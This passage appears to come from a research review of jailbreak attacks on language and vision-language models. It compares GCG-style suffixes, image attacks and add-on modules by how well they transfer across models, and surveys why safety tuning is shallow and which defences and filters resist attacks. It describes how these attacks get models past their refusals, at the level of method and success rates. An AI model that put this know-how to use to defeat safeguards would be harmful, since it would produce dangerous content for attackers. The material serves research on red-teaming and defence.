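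Wertheizer and colleagues also tested five kinds of adaptive attack, each optimised directly against the defended model. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model and raised it in none. GCG's success rate fell by 36 percentage points on Mistral but not at all on Llama 3. An attack that changes the model's internal word representations instead of the text still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models. The defence therefore does more than stop old suffixes from working, but an attacker who knows about it can often still succeed.

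The best evidence on whether the change in representations stops transfer comes from varying the weight on the term that pushes the two models apart. The table gives the results for Mistral. Over-refusal is the change in how often the model refuses requests that only sound harmful, and similarity is CKA with the anchor.

| Weight on pushing apart | Transfer from other models (%) | Change in over-refusal (points) | Similarity on harmful requests | Similarity with GCG suffixes added |
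|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | +32.4 | 0.576 | 0.358 |
| 0.18 | 0.0 | +76.4 | 0.541 | 0.337 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1 | +4.1 | 0.277 | 0.353 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | +49.0 | 0.198 | 0.308 |

Transfer disappeared even when the weight for pushing the models apart was zero. Similarity on harmful requests was then twice as high as with the chosen weight, but it was almost the same on requests with GCG suffixes, the ones that matter for these attacks. The other parts of the training were enough to stop transfer, perhaps because they made the model refuse far more. The chosen weight kept transfer low without this over-refusal, which is valuable in a defence, but over-refusal varies so irregularly with the weight that the weight's role is hard to interpret. To show that similar representations cause transfer, an experiment would have to change the similarity while keeping the target's general readiness to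 refuse the same.

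## Whether gains hold across language models

Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, claimed that its inputs transfer to other models. They made universal suffixes on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and tried them on commercial models whose weights they did not have. They report success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The highest rate is about forty times the lowest, so success depended heavily on the target model. One of the paper's measures counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes works on it, which gives a higher rate than a typical single suffix would.

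These tests involve only whole attacks, so they leave open whether a module's gains carry over as well.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open models. They took three sets of source models that had worked well for Zou's group, made three suffixes on each, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, instead of a list of refusal phrases.

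Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. They did very little on six models, two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety (training on comparisons between better and worse answers). But the type of safety tuning does not explain every result. OpenChat-3.5 had no such training and still resisted, while GPT-3.5, which the paper counts as preference-optimised, was vulnerable when the researchers repeated that part of the original experiment. They found little transfer to GPT-4.

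Using a well-defended source model did not help suffixes transfer. The researchers made suffixes on the six preference-optimised models, singly and in three pairs, and none worked on a Llama-2 chat model unless that model had been a source. Suffixes made on the 7B version failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Even a direct attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers by only four points on average.

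GCG requires its source models to share a tokenizer, so Llama-2 can't be combined with Gemma or Starling. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids this restriction by searching with the models' output probabilities instead of gradients, and reports that mixing models with different vocabularies significantly improves transfer. As with image attacks, part of the improvement may come from the extra source models rather than the search method.

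Meade and colleagues call GCG unreliable because most of its runs fail to find a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent because a suffix made on one set of source models fails on most other models. They do not deny that transferable suffixes exist. An attacker needs only one suffix that works on one valuable target, so a method can be unreliable and transfer inconsistently but still be dangerous.

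### Direct attacks on preference-optimised models

The researchers also found that running GCG directly on models trained only on example answers jailbroke them quickly and often, whereas preference-optimised models were extremely hard to jailbreak. This difference did not show in the models' responses to requests with no attack added. Across five collections of these requests, a copy of Llama-2 trained on the chat model's answers responded harmfully to 0.2%, and the chat model itself to none.

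Later attacks overturned this finding for at least one of the six preference-optimised models. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, while I-GCG and TAO-Attack succeeded on all of them. The task was easier than Meade's because each suffix had to work on only one request. I-GCG and TAO-Attack also started from a suffix that had already worked on a simpler request. When every run started from the same fixed suffix, I-GCG's success rate fell to 68% and TAO-Attack's to 92%.

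A single string can also work on many requests to this model. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted strings to 20 questions and tested them on a set of 200. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a slightly adapted version of GCG succeeded 50.8% of the time, and their modified version succeeded 77.8% of the time. Their strings were 100 tokens long, compared with 20 in Meade's experiments, so part of the resistance Meade's group measured may have come from using shorter strings.

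The finding about input transfer has held up better.

### Removing unneeded constraints

Yang and colleagues argue that GCG's objective is stricter than an attacker needs. They object, as does the AdvPrefix paper, that its loss rewards one exact opening. The loss also counts every token of that opening, including late ones where a change in wording or formatting would make no difference. Models tend toward different wording and formatting, so a search that has to account for these details may produce a string that works only on the source model.

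Their method removes both requirements. The prompt includes instructions for how the model should begin its response, which makes the desired opening a natural one, and the loss covers only the first few tokens. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, with the gain in points in brackets.

| Target model | Made on Llama-3-8B (%) | Made on Llama-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2 → 21.0 (18.8) | source |
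| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | source | 2.5 → 5.2 (2.7) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 → 10.7 (10.4) | 1.0 → 15.8 (14.8) |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 → 87.5 (56.0) | 25.3 → 81.8 (56.5) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 → 58.8 (34.8) | 32.3 → 67.0 (34.7) |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 → 88.2 (70.4) | 18.7 → 82.3 (63.6) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 → 72.2 (25.4) | 57.3 → 80.2 (22.9) |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 → 13.5 (7.7) | 6.7 → 16.7 (10.0) |
| Average | 18.4 → 50.3 (31.9) | 20.5 → 49.9 (29.4) |

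All fourteen gains, from two source models with seven targets each, are positive, which is good evidence that the gains transfer across targets. But the averages are a poor guide to any one target, because Qwen2, Yi and Vicuna account for nearly three quarters of the total gain with either source. On Gemma, GPT-4 and the Llama model not used as the source, the mean gain is 12.3 points with Llama-3 as the source and 9.2 with Llama-2.

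The smaller gains are also less certain. On Gemma, the modified attack from Llama-3 averaged 10.7% with a standard deviation of 9.9 points over three runs, so a single high run could account for most of the gain.

Yang and colleagues also removed each demand separately. With Llama-3 as the source, telling the model how to begin raised the average success rate from 18.4% to 44.8%, while shortening the loss on its own lowered it to 14.1%. Making both changes raised it to 50.3%, so shortening the loss added 5.5 points once the other change was in place. The interaction defined earlier is $I = (50.3 - 44.8) - (14.1 - 18.4) = 9.8$ points, which means the two changes strengthen each other. With Llama-2 as the source, shortening the loss added only 0.6 points to the gain from telling the model how to begin. The benefit of shortening the loss was concentrated on one target, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where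 it raised success from 4.7% to 21.0% when the strings came from Llama-3.

Since most of the gain comes from an instruction in the prompt, it matters how well that instruction would work without optimised text. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran this kind of control for a different template, and meaningless filler inside it scored 72%. The comparison with GCG can't separate the instruction's direct effect from its effect on the search.

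With Llama-3 as the source model, the method also raised success on the source itself, from 31.5% to 85.2%, a proportional gain similar to that on the targets. Average success on the targets was 58% of the source rate before the change and 59% after. This ratio is crude because some targets are easier to jailbreak than the source, but it suggests that the method strengthened the attack in general instead of closing the gap between source and targets. With Llama-2 as the source, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation better.

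They tested the changes only with GCG. They say the method doesn't conflict with techniques for making GCG more efficient, which is plausible, but the experiments show only that the gains carry over to other target models, not whether they carry over to other base attacks.

### A large gain on one target

TAO-Attack also changes GCG's objective, along with its search. In its first stage, the loss rewards the desired opening and penalises a refusal after it. Once the model produces the opening, the loss penalises the model's current continuation, because it is often harmless. The search first selects replacement tokens that lie close to the direction of the gradient, then considers how large a change each one makes.

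To test transfer, Xu and colleagues made universal suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tried them on four commercial models.

| Target model | GCG (%) | I-GCG (%) | TAO-Attack (%) | Gain of TAO-Attack over GCG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 82 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo accounts for 52 of the 66 points in the last column. All the percentages are even, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. If so, the gain is four requests on GPT-4 Turbo and one on Gemini 1.5, both too few to rule out chance. The test set also includes the 25 requests the researchers used to fit the suffix, so the rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new requests.

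I-GCG raised the success rate of direct attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 100%, but this gain did not carry over to the four commercial targets. Its average success rate there was 8.5%, the same as GCG's, with a loss of four points on one Gemini model and a gain of four on the other. The transferred attacks were generated on Vicuna, where GCG already succeeded on 98% of requests, so the two comparisons differ in source model as well as target.

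The researchers tested the parts of TAO-Attack separately, but only in direct attacks. The new token selection raised the success rate from 55% to 65%. Replacing I-GCG's target wording with the first-stage loss then raised it to 100%, and the second stage mainly reduced the number of rounds needed. It remains unknown which part produced the 52-point gain on GPT-3.5.

The size of such a gain also depends on how well GCG does in the same experiment. A module that adds 52 points to a GCG run at 30% can add at most 20 points to one at 80%. GCG's reported success rate on GPT-3.5 is 30% in Xu's tests, 46.8% and 57.3% in Yang's, and 87.9% in those by Zou's group. For versions of GPT-4, it ranges from 0% to 53.6%. The papers differ in their source models, suffix lengths and judges, and OpenAI released several versions of both models. Meade and colleagues put little weight on results from commercial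 models because a developer may have patched a model against known suffixes or placed unseen filters around it.

The rewording attack by Lin and colleagues often succeeded when transferred to GPT-4, even though GCG-style suffixes had low success rates against it.

### Images that jailbreak language models

Many language models now accept images. An attacker can change an image's pixels by small amounts, as with a classifier, so I-FGSM and its modules need almost no adaptation. The goal is instead to make the model answer a harmful request that accompanies the image.

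Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open vision-language models. They optimised each image to work with many requests. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps, and also worked on requests not used in the optimisation. Almost none had any effect on another model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model.

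Using eight source models at once did not help either. The image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. For image classifiers, by contrast, using four source networks instead of one nearly doubled the success of momentum I-FGSM on other targets.

The researchers found transfer only between models that were almost copies of one another. When two models had started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data, the share of answers that were both harmful and helpful rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. Further training on the same data gradually removed the effect. Images made using eight such near-copies together worked almost perfectly on a ninth, but did not transfer at all if the ninth had been trained in two stages instead of one.

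The paper reports that serious efforts to transfer attacks between models were largely unsuccessful, but it does not claim that transfer is impossible. Its attack lowered the ordinary loss directly, so the study shows how weak the base attack is between models but not how much a module could add.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, an attack that uses several familiar ideas. UltraBreak optimises a visible pattern on a blank background. At each step it randomly moves, rotates and rescales the pattern, for the same reason that input modules alter the image in attacks on classifiers. The loss also includes a term that discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

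These constraints make the search harder because small changes to the pattern can then cause large jumps in the loss. UltraBreak therefore compares the model's predicted words with the target text by meaning, so that an answer phrased differently also counts as progress. Yang and colleagues relaxed GCG's objective for a similar reason.

Cui and colleagues tested UltraBreak on six open models and three small commercial ones. They report that, with one source model, its average success on other models is substantially higher than that of earlier gradient-based attacks. The reported gain is in input transfer for a complete attack that changes the image, the objective and the training prompts together. A few easy targets could raise the average, as they did for Yang and colleagues. The paper uses "cross-target" to refer to different harmful requests, not different models.

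### FORCE and the size of a 100% improvement

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of a module, with projected gradient descent as the base attack. Its first author also led the study of perceived importance described earlier. They found that tiny changes to the image or to the source model's weights were enough to make the attack's images fail, and that the images relied increasingly on fine, high-frequency detail as the attack went on.

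FORCE adds two components to counter this. One looks for images whose neighbours also succeed, even when the neighbours' representations in the source model's early layers differ from the image's own. The other weakens high-frequency detail when it has more influence than coarser detail. With both components, the attack took 26% longer per measurement than the base attack.

The researchers generated up to 100 images for each of 100 requests on LLaVA-1.5 and counted a request as a success if any of its images worked. They also added two older modules, momentum and random resizing, to the same base attack.

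| Target model | Base attack (%) | With momentum (%) | With resizing (%) | With FORCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61 | 49 | 65 | 69 |
| InstructBLIP | 84 | 78 | 92 | 92 |
| Idefics3 | 53 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama-3.2 Vision | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

FORCE helps on all five targets, by 6.8 points on average. Resizing, a far simpler module from work on classifiers, also helps on all five, by 5.2 points on average. That is about three quarters of FORCE's gain, and resizing ties with FORCE on two targets. Momentum appears to help on Idefics3 and hurt on LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP. With only 100 requests, even the 12-point loss on LLaVA-1.6 could be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that momentum's gains on classifiers carry over to this setting.

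Schaeffer's study and FORCE tested images differently, which may explain why the base attack's high rates on the first three targets seem to contradict Schaeffer's results. Each of Schaeffer's images had to work for many requests, whereas FORCE's attacker can try 100 images on each request. With a single image, the base attack's success on LLaVA-1.6 fell from 61% to 26%, and FORCE did not improve it. On Idefics3, FORCE's gain shrank from 11 points to 6. Some of the remaining successes may be requests that the target would answer even with an ordinary picture, but the comparison of attacks does not include that rate.

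With a different source model, InstructBLIP, FORCE raised success on Idefics3 from 50% to 66% and on Llama-3.2 Vision from 1% to 2%. The paper reports these as improvements of 32% and 100%, though the attack succeeded on 16 more requests for Idefics3 and only one more for Llama-3.2 Vision. To tell a true rise from 1% to 2% apart from chance, an experiment would need about 380 requests even if the module lost none of the base attack's successes, and more than 1,100 if the two attacks succeeded on unrelated requests.

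The same problem affects the results on commercial models. Lin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on three collections of requests and report an average relative improvement of 70%. In percentage points, the nine gains range from 0 to 3 and average 1.3. The paper counts one of them, a rise from 0% to 1% on GPT-5, as a 100% improvement, although a relative improvement over zero is undefined.

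Some of these few successes may not be harmful answers. The paper includes one example for each commercial model. GPT-5 gives general harm-reduction advice about cannabis, Claude Sonnet 4 discusses licensed pest control and the permits it requires, and Gemini 2.5 Pro explains a type of network attack for defensive purposes. When a base attack succeeds on only one request in a hundred, a single lenient judgement can double its measured success rate.

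The low rates on Llama-3.2 Vision also seem specific to the image attack. GCG suffixes made on a Mistral model succeeded on 13% of the same requests, compared with 2% for FORCE. FORCE did better on Qwen2.5-VL, where it succeeded on 11%, compared with 5% for GCG.

### The age of the targets

The largest gains were on old models. Yang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and a GPT-3.5 version from January 2024, along with open models from 2023 and 2024. In Xu's transfer test, the one large gain was on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newest target in that test was Gemini 2 Flash, which Google introduced in December 2024. UltraBreak's commercial targets are Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the smallest versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, from 2025.

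Of these studies, FORCE tested the most recent large commercial models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025. Its results on those models are too close to zero to show whether the module helps. The Anthropic tests described earlier included a 2026 model, Opus 4.6, but they used only complete jailbreaks, so they do not measure how much a module adds on a model that recent.

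## What add-on results show about safety tuning

When one module strengthens attacks on several safety-tuned models, it is tempting to conclude that safety tuning is superficial. The inference has five steps:

1. One module raises the success rate against several safety-tuned models.
2. Nobody fitted the module to those models.
3. The models therefore share a weakness.
4. The weakness lies in their safety tuning.
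5. Safety tuning is therefore shallow.

An experiment can check the first two steps directly. The last three are inferences, and each can be wrong even if all the steps before it are true.

### Gains on several models

Some modules raise attack success on every safety-tuned model in a test. Yang and colleagues' relaxed version of GCG improved transfer to all seven targets from each of two source models, and AdvPrefix improved three forms of attack on four models. In a third example, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) adds a term to GCG's loss that rewards a suffix for drawing more of the model's attention. The paper fits each suffix to a single request and measures how often it works on others.

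| Model | GCG (%) | With the attention term (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 3.5 |

The gain on Qwen is barely larger than the uncertainty in each of its two rates, about three points.

Such gains don't extend to every model. When Ben-Tov and Sharif later added an attention term to a different base attack on Gemma-3-12B, suffixes made from one request became slightly less universal. Adversarial tokenization also weakened AutoDAN on Gemma 2 for one set of requests. Researchers seldom publish modules that fail, so the literature probably makes modules look more general than they are. The first step holds for particular modules on particular sets of models.

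### What "not fitted" means

The second step matters because a module fitted to each model separately could succeed for a different reason on each. Most direct attacks involve some fitting. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the weight of their attention term separately for each model, and GCG used each model's gradients to find the suffixes. The three weights differed by less than a factor of two, and they report that a value within that range generally works, so the tuning may not have mattered much. AdvPrefix depends more on its target, since it selects openings that the target model is already likely to produce.

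Transfer tests such as those by Yang and colleagues are the best evidence for this step, because the search never uses the target models. But choosing a design by how well it succeeds on the targets is also a kind of fitting, so the cleanest test would use models released after the design was final.

### A shared weakness or a better attack

An add-on's gain is the difference in success between two attacks on the same model, so it may come from fixing a fault in the base attack. GCG's gradient is often a poor estimate of the effect of replacing a token, and its loss targets one exact opening for the model's response. A module that corrects either fault could help wherever GCG is the base attack, even if the models fail for unrelated reasons. Running the search for more rounds might also raise success on every model, but that would not show that the models share a flaw.

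Evidence from the models' internal activations supports the third step better. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the refusal direction from the activations of four models, and all four then gave harmful answers far more often. They also ran six very different jailbreaks, all of which weakened the activation of this direction, by up to 83%. Researchers compute the direction separately for each model, so the models share a kind of weakness rather than one identical flaw.

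However, a model that complies is not refusing, so a weakly active refusal direction may be little more than a sign that an attack has worked. Removing the direction shows that losing it is enough to stop refusals, but not how each attack stops them.

Attacks seem to get past safety tuning in different ways. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on three models, measuring how clearly a model's activations marked a request as harmful and how strongly its later processing favoured refusal words. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and wraps it in another task, left the weakest signs that the model had recognised the harm. With PAIR and AutoDAN, recognition was stronger but the push towards refusal was still weak. With GCG, that push stayed close to its level for plain harmful requests, and the attack succeeded less often.

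These results are compatible with those of Coalson and Hong, because a model that fails to recognise harm is also unlikely to refuse. But they show that a failure to refuse can have several causes. A module could therefore raise attack success on two models by weakening recognition of harm in one and refusal in the other. Neither study compared attacks with and without modules, so it is unknown how often this happens.

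### Safety tuning or neural networks in general

The fourth step is trivially true in one sense, because a jailbreak gets past a refusal and the model learned to refuse through safety tuning. The more interesting claim is that the attack works because of how developers tune models, and would fail if they tuned them differently.

Another possible explanation is that neural networks in general are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The Skip Gradient Method strengthens attacks on Llama-2, but it also strengthens attacks on image classifiers, which have no safety tuning. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, the search procedures that did best against chat models also did best at planting passages in a search engine, which has no refusals to overcome. Their advantage over other procedures is therefore unlikely to be specific to safety tuning.

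Models may also share training data, input formats or tuning recipes. In Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, suffixes transferred better even though the source models kept their own refusals, so shared training data can improve transfer without shared safety tuning. The conversation format could matter too, because chat models typically place a few fixed marker tokens between the user's text and the answer. None of these studies varied data, format and tuning recipe separately, so the relative importance of the three is unknown.

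A comparison with untuned models could help, but it can't use jailbreak success as the measure. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that untuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of harmful requests without any attack. This leaves little room for a module to raise the success rate, so a small gain wouldn't show where the weakness lies.

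The comparison needs a task that both models usually fail without an attack, such as producing an arbitrary harmless sentence. Let $G_{\text{tuned}}$ and $G_{\text{untuned}}$ be the module's gains on this task, and let $D$ be the difference:

$$D = G_{\text{tuned}} - G_{\text{untuned}}$$

Suppose the module raises attack success from 20% to 40% on the tuned model and from 25% to 45% on the untuned one. Both gains are 20 points, so $D$ is zero, and the module is probably just a better way of controlling a language model. If the untuned model improves only from 25% to 30%, $D$ is 15 points, and tuning has made the module more useful.

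Even then, the cause might be fine-tuning of any kind. To check this, researchers could use the same procedure to train another copy of the same untuned model to decline questions about a harmless subject, such as cooking. If the module bypassed those refusals equally well, the weakness would affect refusals trained this way, whatever their subject.

Retraining offers more direct evidence. Coalson and Hong trained five safety-tuned models further so that their refusals no longer depended on one direction. The average success rate of six attacks across the five models fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The models kept the same architecture and most of what they had learned, so their vulnerability to these attacks was avoidable.

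This shows that tuning can remedy the weakness, but not that tuning caused it. Training on adversarial examples also makes image classifiers more robust, even though their original vulnerability did not come from safety tuning.

### The first few tokens

The fifth step usually rests on the work of Qi and colleagues, who argue that safety tuning acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At each position $k$ in an answer $y$, they gave a tuned model and its untuned original the request $x$ and all the earlier tokens of the answer, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token:

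$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{untuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tuned and untuned models is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the tuned model continued it much as the untuned model would have.

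Ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose one model begins to comply with 0.1% of harmful requests and completes the harmful answer in 90% of those cases. Another begins to comply with 3% but completes the answer in only 3% of those cases. Without an attack, both give a harmful answer about 0.09% of the time. If an attacker can force a compliant opening, the rate rises to 90% on the first model but only to 3% on the second.

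Changing the opening of an answer is also enough to make an untuned model appear safe. When Qi and colleagues started the untuned models' answers with an apology and a refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1% on Llama-2-7B and 1.0% on Gemma-7B. The models had already learned in pre-training that the refused content seldom follows a refusal. Safety tuning could therefore get most of its effect by making answers likely to start with a refusal.

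The researchers think normal training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful beginnings it would need to learn to recover from.

The safety-tuned models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as more tokens of a harmful answer were filled in at the start of their replies. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens.

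Shallow tuning would help explain why changing the target response helped more than changing the loss in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. But AdvPrefix, which changes the opening of that response, also worked by making answers more complete and relevant, which has little to do with refusal.

### Where a suffix acts

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for where a GCG suffix takes effect. When they prevented the marker tokens just before the answer from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, almost every attack failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text stopped attacks only occasionally.

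A patching experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that failed and the other had a suffix that worked. While the model processed the failed prompt, the experiment replaced the attention output at the marker tokens with values recorded from the successful one. In most cases the model then complied, although its input still contained the failed suffix. Replacing signals within the answer as well raised success slightly, and most of that increase came from the first few tokens.

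A successful suffix thus has most of its effect before the answer begins. This fits the claim that safety tuning is shallow, but the experiment didn't measure how deep the tuning goes. An attack could act at the start of an answer just because the start influences everything that follows.

Another result counts against the simplest version of the claim, that tuning affects only the opening of the response. The researchers put a compliant opening in place and again cut off the suffix from the marker tokens. The suffix should no longer have been needed, but with most suffixes, over 60% of the attacks failed. Some resistance evidently persists after the opening, and GCG suffixes help overcome it even though the search optimizes them only to produce the opening.

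Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate the marker tokens more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at one of the later middle layers. The researchers used this finding to build a defence that weakens the strongest attention signals from the user's text. It cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and lowered their scores on tests of general ability by at most about two points. They tested the defence only on existing attack prompts, so it may not work as well against suffixes designed to defeat it. The analysis also doesn't establish that attacks other than GCG work the same way.

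### Deeper and redundant refusal

Even if standard tuning is shallow, developers can train models differently. Qi and colleagues added training examples with answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and reported that this often made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers far beyond the opening. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The test answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the effect could be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

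A model may already recognize harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through an answer and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the text went on. The answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal, so the model may have information about harm that it doesn't normally use to stop.

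Deeper safety training alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Coalson and Hong tested the training proposed by Qi and colleagues as one of their baselines. It reduced average attack success to under 3% on three of five models, but on Gemma 2 9B it only reduced it from 47.5% to 39.6%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it stopped several attacks completely but only lowered GCG's success rate from 46% to 43%.

Their own approach is meant to add redundancy. They call current models "fail-open" because disabling one part of the refusal mechanism lets harmful answers through. They want models that fail closed, as a safety system does when it shuts a machine down after a fault. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that refusal depends on, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them.

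On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed only the latest direction in each training round, the same removal raised the rate to 97%. Both versions had learned several directions that could cause refusal, but only the first had learned to refuse without them.

The ten directions probably provide fewer than ten working safeguards. Only the first five were clearly active on harmful requests, and jailbreaks weakened these by 10% to 58%. The other five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

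Although the average was 1.6%, FlipAttack, which scrambles the request, still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 2 7B also answered fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests, down from 72% to 46%, though the drop was much smaller on most of the other models. A rival defence that trains models to withstand disturbed activations averaged 2.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Redundancy is therefore one way to strengthen refusal, but not necessarily the only one. The experiments did not include reasoning models.

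### Recognising harm and refusing

Weng and colleagues help to specify what is shallow about safety tuning. They compared 18 pairs of untuned and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Simple classifiers trained on the outputs of these parts could distinguish harmful from harmless requests before tuning, and tuning didn't systematically improve the classifiers' performance.

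Safety tuning changed the push towards refusal. The researchers scored how much each part of the network shifted the model's next word towards typical refusal words and away from compliance words, then compared the scores for harmful and harmless requests. After tuning, the feed-forward parts favoured refusal of harmful requests more strongly in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of this push, up from 23% before tuning.

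In six models that write out their reasoning before answering, information about harm remained readable throughout, but the push towards refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and peaked at the start of the answer. It peaked there too when the researchers turned the reasoning off. This extends the findings of Qi and colleagues to newer models, but the result is partly built into the measure, because the measure counts words that usually open refusals. The score would tend to peak at the start of an answer even in a model that could also stop halfway.

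If Weng and colleagues are right, "shallow" describes how tuning turns recognition of harm into refusal, not what the model knows about harm. They suggest that developers may need to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal rather than teach models more about harm. A classifier's ability to read harm from the activations doesn't prove that the model uses the same information, but an intervention gives some support for the link. When the researchers disturbed early attention outputs, the push towards refusal changed, and restoring the later feed-forward outputs removed much of the change.

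### When transfer fails

Failed transfer does not prove robustness either. A suffix may fail because the target resists it, because it depends on peculiarities of the model it was made on, or because the base attack is weak. For example, the images made by Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke the models they were made on but almost no others. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted transferred suffixes in tests by Meade and colleagues, but later direct attacks succeeded against it.

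Published defences have often failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

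The earlier tests used fixed collections of known attacks or standard methods such as GCG, with limited computation and without adapting the attacks to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and note that expert humans routinely do better. A module's failure to improve GCG against a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

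If an attack succeeds on none of 200 requests, its true success rate on similar requests is probably below about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval). That limit applies only to the attack and settings tested.

The same caution applies to the newer defences. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR directly against each retrained model, which is a harder test than transfer, but they used the attacks' default versions. AnchorRep, which separates a model's representations from another model's, stopped old suffixes far better than it stopped some attacks optimised against it.

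Nasr and colleagues also set a demanding standard. They ask whether a defence can hold at all against an attacker with plenty of computing power, not how hard it is to break. A defence that fails their test may still stop attackers with less time or skill.

### The model and the system around it

Most of these experiments test attacks on the model alone. A deployed service may also have an input filter, which checks the user's request, and an output filter, which checks the answer. An attack on such a service has to get past both filters as well as the model's own refusals.

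Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten attacks against six filters. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of the attacks, and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. To measure false alarms, they also ran the filters on 417 plain harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

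| Filter | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77 | 5 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 6 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 |
| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 99 | 14 |

PromptGuard's near-perfect detection of jailbreaks means little, because it flagged every harmless request too. The result for o3 is better evidence, since o3 typically let through fewer than 5% of the attack prompts. Its false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use, because the harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful topics, such as the history of bomb technology.

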